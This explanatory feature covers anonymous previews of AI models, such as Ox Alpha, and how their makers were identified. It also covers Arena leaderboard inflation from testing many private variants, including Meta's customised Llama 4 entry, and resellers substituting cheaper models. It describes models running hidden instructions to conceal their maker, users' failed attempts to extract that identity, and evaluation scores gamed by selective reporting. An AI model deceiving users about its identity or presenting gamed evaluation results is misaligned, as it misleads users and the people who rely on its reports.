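People tried to guess who had made the model. Z.ai was the favourite, partly because it had previewed GLM-5 under the name Pony Alpha. One analysis of how the model split up text pointed to Microsoft's MAI family instead, and others suggested Xiaomi, Google or DeepSeek. Constantin reported that by the weekend the analyst Andrew Curran thought people seemed "less sure of anything" than the night before. According to GitKraken, bettors on Polymarket, a prediction market, heavily favoured a new GLM model. Anyone at Z.ai or a partner company who knew who had made the model could have won money by betting on it.

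Users could not find out who made Ox Alpha by asking it. CTGT, a research firm, found that the model ran with hidden instructions not to reveal anything about its origin. Xi records about 300 attempts by users to make it name its developer, and none produced a credible answer. After the developer was revealed, Xi put the same questions to the public version. It identified itself as Z.ai's GLM, which showed that Z.ai could turn the secrecy off.

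By then, CTGT and others had traced the model to the GLM family from technical clues such as its token counts and error messages. Z.ai confirmed this to Bloomberg on Wednesday 26 August and said it would publish the weights of the model, GLM-5.3-Flash, that night. It said the codename came from a recent Chinese film, *Niu Lai* ("Ox Comes"). According to Xi, the released version has a context window of 1,310,720 tokens, so its configuration had changed since the preview.

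Some users had a practical reason to know who had developed the model. Riley pointed out that the US Commerce Department had put Z.ai, under its former name Zhipu AI, on its Entity List in January 2025. The department said in its rule that the listed companies help to modernise China's military. During Ox Alpha's first days, a programmer whose employer avoids companies on that list could comply with the policy only by not using the model.

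The maker's identity was also relevant to the model's answers. CTGT compared Ox Alpha's replies to politically sensitive questions with its replies to matched neutral ones. On Xinjiang and Taiwan, the model answered much as an American model would. On Xi Jinping and the legitimacy of China's government, it was as restrictive as DeepSeek V4 Flash, the most censored model CTGT had tested. CTGT found this while Ox Alpha was still anonymous, so a careful tester could detect the restrictions without knowing who made the model. But most people were using it to write code and would have had no reason to test for them.

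### Conflicting promises about data

OpenRouter wrote in its listing that the provider kept prompts and answers but did not train on them. OpenCode advertised that its provider for the same model kept nothing. Both statements may have been true, since Z.ai could have run separate services for the two platforms with different settings. Users could not confirm this with the provider because neither platform would name it.

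OpenRouter's documents may also have conflicted. Riley reported on 23 August that the broader terms then covering anonymous previews allowed training, evaluation and improvement, while the listing ruled out training. The 14 September version makes permission to train depend on the listing, which removes the conflict. It is unclear whether OpenRouter added that condition in September or the August terms already contained it, in which case the listing would have prevailed all along.

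The data terms in these listings have improved over the year. Under the terms for Pony Alpha in February and Hunter Alpha in March, the provider logged every prompt and might use it to improve the model. Ox Alpha's provider kept prompts but did not train on them, and in November the listing for Crouton Alpha said only that the provider "may" keep them, without specifying for how long. Some users could not have accepted even the best of these terms. Constantin noted that European data protection law requires a contract with a named processor, which nobody can sign with an anonymous company.

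### Ten codenames

OpenAI previewed models on OpenRouter at least three times in 2025, and xAI, NVIDIA and Mistral also released models there under codenames. Most of the well-known cases since then have come from China. Politis, a Cypriot newspaper, attributed the model Owl Alpha to Meituan, a Chinese technology group best known for food delivery, and Xi identifies it as LongCat-2.0.

Pony Alpha was listed on 6 February 2026, according to an article on *GLM-5*, and Z.ai claimed it five days later. Elephant Alpha followed on 13 April, according to AI Engineer Programming's *Elephant Alpha*. The table counts days only where the preview's start and end dates are both firm, except for Big Pickle, where it counts up to the last day Xi checked.

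| Codename | True model | Developer | Platform | Days anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha | GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | OpenRouter | – |
| Optimus Alpha | GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | OpenRouter | – |
| Polaris Alpha | GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | OpenRouter | – |
| Pony Alpha | GLM-5 | Z.ai | OpenRouter, Kilo | 5 |
| Hunter Alpha | MiMo-V2-Pro | Xiaomi | OpenRouter | About 7 |
| Elephant Alpha | Ling-2.6-flash | Inclusion AI (Ant group) | OpenRouter | – |
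| Owl Alpha | LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | OpenRouter | – |
| Ox Alpha | GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | OpenRouter, OpenCode | 6 |
| HungerG | Early version of Step 5 | StepFun | OpenCode, Qoder | – |
| Big Pickle | Not revealed | Not revealed | OpenCode | At least 283 |

In November 2026 the Shanghai company StepFun advertised its next model, Step 5, by revealing that it had made HungerG. City News Service's *StepFun Claims 'HungerG' Ahead of Flagship AI Model Launch* reports that the reveal came in a teaser video, after HungerG had climbed into OpenCode's weekly top three. StepFun's chairman, Yin Qi, named HungerG after *The Hunger Games* and called it an early test version of Step 5.

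OpenCode introduced Big Pickle on 18 November 2025, in a slot that another anonymous model, Code Supernova, had held since early October. The model behind the name was still undisclosed on 28 August 2026. Xi's best guess, with low to medium confidence, is that it is GLM-5 or GLM-5.1. GLM-5 came out about three months after Big Pickle appeared, so if Xi is right, either Z.ai was running it very early or OpenCode has changed the model behind the name. A codename that lasts this long works as a product name rather than a label for a prelaunch test, and nobody's reputation is attached to it.

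### Why companies withhold the name

Companies and platforms most often say they preview models anonymously so that people will judge them without being influenced by the brand. According to 凤凰网, OpenRouter co-founder Alex Atallah said the platform and the developer of Quasar Alpha wanted to see how people would use and rate the model without knowing who had made it. This is plausible, since some people will forgive a poor answer from a famous company's model.

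But the feature reports no experiment to support its argument about the brand effect. OpenRouter could easily test it by showing half its users the real name and half the codename, then comparing the two groups' ratings and continued use of the model. Without such a test, nobody can tell how much a brand distorts people's judgement, or whether anonymity removes the distortion. Free access is another distortion, because it attracts people who would never pay for the model.

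People still think about brands when a model's name is hidden. For a week in March, many developers believed that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's next model, V4. Daniel Dewhurst, an engineer who analysed it, told Reuters that its style of reasoning was probably the strongest clue. A user quoted by NDTV disagreed, saying "even DeepSeek v3 is much better". The developer turned out to be Xiaomi, so DeepSeek had been credited with and blamed for another company's model. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's AI team and used to work at DeepSeek, described Hunter Alpha as an "early internal test build", Greenberg reported.

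Testing under real conditions is a stronger reason. Users run models on messy projects for hours, and having thousands of them at once shows whether the servers can cope. GitKraken suggests that Z.ai needed this testing for Ox Alpha because the model handled images and video, while GLM-5.3, released days earlier, handled only text. But such testing doesn't require anonymity. A free preview under Z.ai's own name would have drawn plenty of traffic, and users would have known where to report faults.

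Anonymity protects the developer's reputation if the test goes badly. According to GitKraken, a company can quietly switch off a model that performs poorly or costs too much to run. Outsiders would see only a codename disappear from the catalogue, whether the developer withdrew the model because it had behaved dangerously or because it was slow. Users who had relied on a dangerous model would not know to check their work.

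Secrecy from rivals is a weaker reason for anonymity, because rivals can try the model like anyone else and its name seldom stays hidden for long. Taibo's *Insiders* (2026), a report on a small financial news site, cited unnamed sources to identify Pony Alpha as GLM-5 while the model was still officially anonymous. According to the same report, Kilo had already hinted that the model was an evolved version of a lab's most popular open-source model. Hunter Alpha's identity stayed better hidden, mostly because people had settled on the wrong answer. Anonymity might still give a developer a few days in which competitors don't know whose model it is.

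Publicity is the most visible effect of anonymous previews. The Next Web judged that Z.ai got about a week of free publicity from Ox Alpha, and Politis thought the strategy had worked because the model drew as much attention as a full launch campaign before anyone knew who had made it. Speculation about a model's developer may also affect share prices. Taibo reported that Zhipu's shares reached a new high on 10 February, the day before the company claimed Pony Alpha. Other news may have contributed, but anyone who knew that Zhipu had made the model was better informed than investors who were guessing. Publicity also makes unbiased feedback harder to get, since people who try a model to work out who made it are not an ordinary sample of users.

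Chinese companies newer to foreign markets have the most to gain from anonymous previews, which may be why they now use them so often. Other companies use them too. Hindustan Times names ByteDance, Alibaba and Sea, a Singaporean internet company, among those that launched models in 2026 without at first claiming them.

Developers could keep most of these benefits while telling users more. The model lists that ordinary providers submit to OpenRouter already have an optional field for the country of each data centre. A stealth listing could give that country, a date for deleting prompts and the safety tests the developer has run, without naming the developer. Giving the country would make the developer easier to identify, though a company that wants the attention might not mind.

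## Unreleased models in blind-voting arenas

Blind-voting arenas depend on hiding every model's name while people judge it, so a codename withholds little from voters except the name they would otherwise see a moment later. An anonymous preview stands out more on a model gateway, where almost every other model is listed with its maker's name. The bigger issue in an arena is that the developer of an unreleased model sees its score privately and can keep it from everyone else.

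### From a vote to a rating

Arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. It calls each contest between two unnamed models a battle. Voters pick a winner or declare a tie, and only votes cast before the names appear count. Arena throws out conversations in which the user tried to make a model identify itself. When it strengthened this filter in July 2025, such conversations accounted for less than 4% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

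Arena can't rank models by counting wins, because some face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a skill score and looks for the set of scores that best explains all the votes. On the scale Arena borrowed from chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 20 points about 53%. Few voters would notice a 20-point difference, but it can move a model several places on the leaderboard.

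### What a developer gets from a test

Arena counts a model as unreleased if nobody can download its weights and no public service offers it. Under Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as of late October 2026, every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles include only public models. Unreleased models could therefore appear in up to 80% of battles.

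An older version of Arena's policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, limited the data that a developer received along with its rating to samples of up to 20% of the votes. The current version gives no figure. A developer that runs the model on its own servers sees every prompt sent to it anyway. If the company releases the model, Arena lists the score under the official name. If it doesn't, the codename disappears, and the policy does not require anyone to say later whose model it was. In 2025 LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models.

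### gpt2-chatbot, Nano Banana and HappyHorse

In late April 2024 a model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on the site with no label or documentation. Users could select it from a menu and chat with it directly, so the test was not yet blind. Willison's *My notes on gpt2-chatbot* (2024) judged it comparable to GPT-4 Turbo and called the lack of transparency "both entertaining and infuriating". The site soon removed it, and ZDNET's *Is this mystery chatbot really GPT-4.5 in disguise?* reported that two apparent variants arrived about a week later. According to Willison's *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI* (2024), an error message had by then exposed details of OpenAI's platform, confirming that OpenAI had made the model.

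Google's image generator Nano Banana kept its codename after the reveal. Arena listed it on 26 August 2025 as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, with "nano-banana" in brackets. A week later, Arena had to filter votes in a different arena because new visitors were asking models for pictures when image output was switched off. By October 2026, Google's latest image model was listed on the leaderboard as "gemini-nano-banana-2.1".

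Alibaba claimed the video generator HappyHorse in April 2026. According to 凤凰网, the company's ATH innovation team built it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks models that nobody has claimed, so Alibaba could wait until HappyHorse was in first place before admitting to it, and could have said nothing if it had ranked poorly.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how developers use this freedom. They combined data on two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. More than half of the team worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting too few battles.

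Arena's public datasets leave out battles with unreleased models, so *The Leaderboard Illusion* uses about 5,800 battles collected from the site between January and March 2025. The researchers asked the codenamed models who had made them, and attributed a model to a company when its answers were consistent. Models sometimes get this wrong, so the counts are approximate. The paper attributes 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. The researchers found none from academic labs. The abstract of the NeurIPS version no longer names Meta, and refers instead to "one provider" that tested 27 models and released one, which ranked second.

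Testing more variants also gives a company more data. When Singh and colleagues entered three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data Arena had generated, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. They also trained a model on mixtures with increasing shares of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues counter that ArenaHard results correlate closely with Arena's own.

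### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters N variants that are all equally good. Each one's measured score equals its true skill plus a random error, which depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. The errors average zero, so any single score is right on average. But the developer publishes only the highest, and among equals the highest score belongs to the variant with the luckiest error. Its expected value is

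true skill + s × m(N)

where s is the standard error (the typical size of the random error) and m(N) is the average largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 variants, m(N) is about 2.0. With a standard error of 10 points, the published score is on average 20 points too high, although no variant is better than the others. Some inflation is close to certain. The chance that all 27 errors fall below +10 is 0.84 multiplied by itself 27 times, or about 1%.

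The standard error of a model's score is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, if ties are rare and the model faces opponents of similar strength whose scores are well established.

| Variants tested | Inflation with 1,200 votes each (standard error 10) | Inflation with 3,000 votes each (standard error 6.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 |
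| 27 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 22 | 14 |

A standard error of 10 points is realistic for an Arena score. In March 2025 Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of just under 11 if they are the usual 95% intervals. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

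Arena objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can publish the higher score and drop the lower one benefits from noise.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Arena ran its own simulation and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave much larger gains, about 50 points for 20 variants in the body of their paper but about 100 points for only 10 in a summary box. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on Arena's side of the dispute, objected that the simulation only drew scores from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers had chosen. The body of Singh and colleagues' paper describes simulated battles and a Bradley-Terry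 fit, so the team probably redid the simulation without updating the box.

The note makes a better point that variants differ in quality, so such large gains can partly reflect the real improvement of picking a better one. If the true skills of the 27 variants also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner's measured score will on average be 28 points above the family's average, half from skill and half from luck. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job, which seems fair for the half that is skill.

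Arena also says that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in, which is true but can be slow. If a score based on 1,200 test votes is 20 points too high, another 1,200 fresh votes reduce the excess to 10 points, and it takes 10,800 fresh votes to reduce it to 2. Until 2025, Arena listed a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, including those from the test. The score a company quoted in its launch announcement could therefore come entirely from the votes it had used to choose that model.

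### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download, on 5 April 2025. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", enough for second place. But people who tried the downloadable model found it noticeably worse than the one on the leaderboard.

The experimental Llama 4 model ranked on LMArena was different from the one Meta released. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). With style control, an option that adjusts for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped to fifth. LMArena then tested the released version, which stood in 32nd place on 12 April. The Decoder cautioned that the scores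 of neighbouring models often differ very little, so the drop in rank looks larger than the drop in score.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name on the site, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that no rule expressly forbade customised versions. Meta defended itself by saying that it experiments with all kinds of versions. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models by then, so his account is not first-hand,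 but it matches what LMArena found.

Lucky votes could not have caused a fall of 30 places. The score of 1417 may well have been accurate for the model that voters saw, in which case more votes would only have confirmed it. New votes correct the inflation that comes from picking the best of many scores, but they do not help when the ranked model differs from the released one, so someone also has to check that the two are the same.

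### What Arena changed

Arena denied having an unstated policy that favoured large companies. It said that it had published rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It added that Cohere itself had tested nine models since January 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants. A small lab that read the existing rules could therefore have missed that this was allowed, while Meta tested 27 variants.

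Arena also promised to mark scores as provisional until a model had 2,000 fresh votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Under the rule it adopted in September 2025, any model tested anonymously and then released, regardless of how many models its developer tested, gets a "preliminary" tag until it has "enough" fresh votes. The rule doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

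Arena added a safeguard against the Maverick problem, but only for models listed before release. Some time between December 2025 and April 2026, it began letting developers get a leaderboard score before general release if they let people chat with the model on Arena, publicly commit to a full release within two weeks of the score, and confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If the versions turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again. The policy doesn't require written confirmation for models that are tested under a codename and listed only after release, for which Arena relies on the fresh votes.

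Earlier versions of the policy, including Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), also allowed a developer to choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. A prompt written to please voters could recreate part of the gap between the ranked Maverick and the released one. The late-2026 policy no longer contains the sentence allowing developers to choose the prompt, but Arena doesn't say there that the practice has ended.

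Arena has not met Singh and colleagues' main demand, which was to publish the score of every variant it tests. It also has not adopted the cap they suggested, for example three variants at a time per provider. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop the test, and it will publish the result. The developer of an unreleased model, however, can withdraw it at any time, and the score stays private. Arena defends this by arguing that companies would otherwise run the same comparisons privately, and that a ranking is only useful for models people can get. It also has a commercial reason, since it sells evaluations to AI labs, which might buy fewer if every failed experiment became public.

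As a less demanding reform, Arena could keep the codenames and failures private but print, next to each new score, the number of variants the developer had tested. A reader who knew that a model was the best of 27 could then estimate how many points to subtract.

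## Finding out which model a service runs

Arena could run both the Llama 4 model ranked on its leaderboard and the one Meta released, so it could show that they differed. A customer of an ordinary AI product has only its name, its answers and whatever the company discloses. Outsiders have nonetheless worked out which models were behind several products, sometimes because a company was careless and sometimes by measuring the service. Such measurements are good at linking a model to a company's model family but much worse at identifying the exact version, which someone would need to know before relying on a system card.

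### Composer 2's undisclosed base model

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 and advertised "frontier-level coding intelligence" without saying that it had started from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. A developer who posts as Fynn found out within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet and displays what passes between them. One request included Cursor's internal identifier for the model, which contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". The "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the developer rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. Fynn could identify the base model only because Cursor had failed to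 block inspection at launch and had left the base model's name in the identifier.

Cursor confirmed the finding the same day. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing spent on the final model, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, the first stage of training. Neither figure measures how much of Kimi remains in Composer 2. Cursor's extra training data was mostly code, so most of the model's ability in other subjects may still come from Moonshot's training.

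The *Composer 2 Technical Report*, published the same month, named Kimi K2.5 and explained how Cursor had chosen it. Cursor tested models on coding knowledge, keeping track of a program's state, and predicting Cursor's own code, and also considered how efficiently they would run. Cursor could have included this information in one paragraph of its launch post.

Willison (2026) reproduced Moonshot's statement of 20 March, in which the company explained that Cursor reached Kimi through Fireworks AI, which hosts models. VentureBeat nevertheless questioned whether Cursor had met the attribution terms in Kimi's licence, which Moonshot did not mention in its statement.

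Composer 2.5, which Cursor launched in May, started from the same Kimi weights. By November, Cursor had told two US House committees that it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download) because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The committees had spent seven months examining how American companies use such models. In their joint report, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's select committee on China warned that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing its origin. The committees concluded that much of this use is hard to track, even though they, unlike customers, could ask companies for internal records. The Trump administration has considered requiring companies to state on their websites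 that they use Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The plan would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen.

### One name, different models over time

A company can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, as Microsoft apparently did with Sydney in India, where users had no way to see the change.

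Few cases of a provider silently switching models are on the public record, probably because a customer can only prove a switch by comparing the service with measurements from before it. Few people keep such measurements, and a drop in quality could have other causes. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that observed silent substitutions on commercial gateways. It also notes that coding services charge according to the model they claim to use, so a provider can save money by quietly serving a cheaper one.

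Replacing a model without notice is a problem when a customer has paid for that particular model or tested it before relying on it. Changing versions is not dishonest in itself. For example, a programmer who calls OpenAI's "chat-latest" label has asked for whichever version OpenAI currently recommends.

### Resellers that claim to sell famous models

Substitution is better documented among unofficial resellers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not sell access everywhere, and their prices are high for a student or a small laboratory, so other services now promise the same models at lower prices and without regional limits. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs (an API is the interface through which one program uses another). The paper applies the term only to services that sell access on their own credentials and do not document where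 they get their models.

Researchers found 17 such services in the published code of 187 academic papers, most of which had been accepted at peer-reviewed venues. People whose identities could not be verified ran 15 of the 17, and four services had shut down before the researchers wrote up their results. A paper that used one of these services to study GPT-5 may therefore describe a different model.

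The researchers tested 24 endpoints on three popular services, each endpoint an address that claimed to serve one particular model. They used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap, which sends a model a few carefully written questions and compares the answers with stored answers from known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed, another three (12.50%) gave answers unusually far from the official model's, and the remaining ten passed both checks. The services also did worse at real tasks. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. In safety tests, the resold models sometimes scored as less harmful than the official ones and sometimes as nearly twice as harmful.

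Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching a different model is evidence, but not proof, that the reseller substituted that model, and that it cannot show intent. An overloaded service can also give bad answers while running the right model. The result covers only these three services, which the researchers chose partly for their popularity, so 45.83% is not an estimate for resold access in general.

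They left out OpenRouter on the ground that it discloses where it sends requests, but OpenRouter deliberately withholds the destination for its anonymous previews. Still, users of these previews at least know that the model's name is a codename, whereas a reseller's customer is given a false name and has no reason to question it.

### Why asking the model doesn't work

Asking a model what it is can produce a wrong name, because its answer depends on its training data and on the operator's hidden instructions. Training text now contains a lot of other models' output, so a model may give a rival's name. Xi notes that people running GLM models on their own machines had seen them identify themselves as Claude. Hidden instructions conceal a model's name more reliably than training teaches it. Ox Alpha's users could not get it to name its maker until Z.ai had claimed it.

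Asking a model about its abilities is also unreliable. When Xi questioned GLM-5.3-Flash after the reveal, it gave its context window as 128,000 tokens, about a tenth of the true figure. Xi also sent each of LLMmap's eight questions three times to both GLM-5.3-Flash and its sibling GLM-5.3. In 14 of the 16 pairings of model and question, the answers varied between identical requests, and their style did not distinguish the two models. LLMmap's stored fingerprints come from 52 models that predate July 2024, hardly any of them Chinese, so it would have had little chance of identifying a Chinese model from 2026.

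Asking a model to identify itself can still work if it has not been instructed to hide its identity. Singh and colleagues relied on this method to identify codenamed models on Arena, so their counts for Meta and Google could be too low if either company hid some of its variants better than others.

### Matching a model's settings

Xi's protocol, published in August 2026, starts from evidence that is harder for an operator to disguise than a model's name. The investigator recovers the model's advertised settings from web archives, searches a catalogue for models with the same settings, compares how the services count tokens, and finally checks behaviour. At any of these four stages, the investigator can stop and answer "cannot attribute".

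The archives matter because settings change. When Xi first compared past anonymous models with current catalogue entries, only one of seven matched exactly. Five did when compared with what each developer had advertised at launch.

For Ox Alpha, Xi took the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue on 23 August, three days into the preview, and applied a series of filters.

| Filter | Models left |
|---|---|
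| Whole catalogue | 422 |
| Context window of 1,048,576 tokens | 48 |
| Longest answer of 131,072 tokens | 6 |
| Reasoning always on, at maximum effort by default | 3 |
| Accepts text, images and video | 1 |

The first filter removed most of the catalogue but left 48 models, because 1,048,576 (2^20) is a common value, since engineers like powers of two. The maximum answer length is also a power of two, but fewer models share both values.

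The final filter is less informative than it looks. Xi lists the three entries that remained before it as Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3 and a label for the latest GLM model. GLM-5.3 handled only text, so the single entry left after the filter appears to be Ox Alpha. The filter showed that no other model in the catalogue accepted the same inputs, as one would expect of a new model. The useful result came one step earlier, when the only entries besides Ox Alpha pointed to Z.ai's GLM line. Xi carried the pool of six into the next stage to avoid discarding the right family too soon.

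### Counting tokens

Every developer has a tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. Tokenizers have different vocabularies, so a word that is a single token in one may be split in two by another. Services charge by the token, so they normally report how many tokens each prompt contained.

The reported number includes hidden text, because the service puts its own instructions in front of what the user types. Let T(x) be the number of tokens the tokenizer makes from a text x. For a user's prompt u on a service with hidden text h,

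reported count = T(h) + T(u)

Now send the same prompt to two services that share a tokenizer but have different hidden texts, h1 and h2. The difference between their counts is

[T(h1) + T(u)] − [T(h2) + T(u)] = T(h1) − T(h2)

If the tokenizers match, the prompt's token count, T(u), cancels. The difference then depends only on the hidden instructions, so it stays the same whatever the prompt's length or language. If the tokenizers don't match, T(u) does not cancel, and the difference will usually vary from one prompt to the next.

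The argument holds only if the tokenizer always cuts the same text in the same way, the service reports its counts honestly, and the hidden text ends with a fixed marker so that its last word can't merge with the first word of the prompt. Under these conditions, two services with the same tokenizer must show a constant difference, but a constant difference does not prove that they share a tokenizer.

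Xi measured Ox Alpha while it was anonymous and GLM-5.3-Flash after Z.ai had claimed it.

| Prompt | Ox Alpha | GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Chinese | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Short, English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Long, Chinese | 198 | 123 | 75 |
| Long, English | 197 | 122 | 75 |

Z.ai's own service returned the same token counts as OpenRouter's public listing, so OpenRouter had not distorted them. Before the reveal, when GLM-5.3-Flash was not yet available, Xi had found the same constant difference of 75 tokens when comparing Ox Alpha with GLM-5.3 and the older GLM-5.2. The simplest explanation is that Ox Alpha's hidden instructions were 75 tokens longer than the public models', which would be about enough for an instruction not to discuss the model's origin.

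Short prompts can mislead because a difference in token counts that grows with the length of the text can look constant. If one tokenizer produces 5% more tokens than another, their counts differ by one on each of two 20-token questions, but by ten on a 200-token text. Xi had this problem with three models unrelated to GLM.

| Candidate | Difference on short prompts | Difference on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
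| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 | 75 | 75 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 or 4 | −1 to 5 |

On short prompts, Step 3.7 Flash matched as well as the true family did, with the same number. Longer texts ruled out all three false matches. Kimi K3 counts as a false match only because Xi allowed the difference to vary by up to two tokens on the short prompts but required an exact match on the full set. The stricter rule therefore accounts for part of the improvement, although the Step 3.7 Flash result shows that longer texts also help by themselves.

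Xi also discarded one prompt from a separate run of 16. The difference was 75 on the other 15, but on this one Ox Alpha reported 105 tokens the first time and 20 the next. Dropping prompts at will could make almost anything match, so Xi removes a prompt only if the target's counts change between identical requests, and does so before comparing the candidates.

Other people arrived at the same model family using similar methods. A developer known as unclecode built modelprint, a tool that runs nine checks on a service. Riley reported that Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of them, including all four token counts, while no other lab's best candidate matched more than two of those counts. Unclecode warned that a match may show only that two models share infrastructure, since a lab can run different models on the same system. Testers can also interpret token counts differently, and one read them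 as evidence of an encoding that OpenAI developed.

### Behaviour, and a test of silent switching

The last stage is to examine how the service behaves, such as how it phrases errors and refusals, which file types it accepts, and which recent events it has information about. Xi places less weight on this evidence than on settings and token counts. An independent investigation of Ox Alpha, which used more than 600 requests, inferred from the model's knowledge of recent events that it was GLM-5. The settings pointed to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai's announcement confirmed. Developers often build a new version on an older one without adding much recent text, so a knowledge cutoff may reflect the age of the older version instead of the new one.

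The model's behaviour becomes more important if a dishonest operator falsifies the token counts. Xi simulated this by running a Kimi model behind a service labelled GLM-5.3 and altering the counts to match. The token test accepted the fake, but the model's answers revealed it by naming Kimi and its maker, Moonshot. An operator who forges counts could also remove this clue by instructing the model not to name itself, as Z.ai did with Ox Alpha.

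The token test does better with silent changes of version, where the operator has no reason to expect a check. In a controlled simulation, Xi switched a service from GLM-5.3 to OpenAI's older, cheaper GPT-4o mini under the same label. Before the switch, the service's token counts matched an earlier record of GLM-5.3 exactly on all five prompts. Afterwards, the differences ranged from −7 to 23 tokens. Xi did not test any commercial product for such switching. Customers could run the same check if they saved the counts for a few fixed prompts on the day they approved a model. But it would miss a change between versions that share a tokenizer, which is the kind a developer is most likely to make.

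### The limits of Xi's protocol

Xi is the protocol's only author, and Ox Alpha is its only complete blind test. Xi wrote the paper after the reveal and had not deposited a prediction in advance. The evidence that Xi made the prediction before the reveal is a set of measurements dated 23 August, and those dates come from Xi's own records. Xi acknowledges this and now recommends publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, which would later show that the prediction existed and that nobody had altered it. Independent work on Ox Alpha at the time makes backdating by Xi unlikely, but other people's public guesses also made the test less blind.

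In ten further cases, the real model was known. The settings at launch matched the released product's in seven cases, were within 1% in two, and differed in one. None pointed to the wrong company. In most of these cases, however, the archived page already named the real model, so they show that the advertised settings were accurate but do not show that an investigator could have identified an unknown model from them. Three other cases relied on archives alone. Xi declined to name a candidate for one of these, a model with the common limit of 128,000 tokens.

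Some changes can't be detected at any stage. Companies often *quantize* a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on less hardware. This can make its answers slightly worse, but it doesn't change the tokenizer or the advertised settings. New weights with the same tokenizer also go undetected. GLM-5.3-Flash has a different internal design from GLM-5.3, and Xi had not predicted that Ox Alpha would be the Flash model. The checks take only about 100 requests, but anyone who wants to run them on an OpenRouter preview has to consider the licence's ban on reverse engineering.

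### How OpenRouter masked Quasar Alpha

The platforms know that people will look for clues to a model's source. According to Roo Code, when OpenAI offered OpenRouter an unreleased model to test in 2025, OpenRouter's staff had about 24 hours to remove signs of where it came from. They rewrote the error messages and changed the reference numbers attached to replies, both of which vary between companies. The model went public under the name Quasar Alpha.

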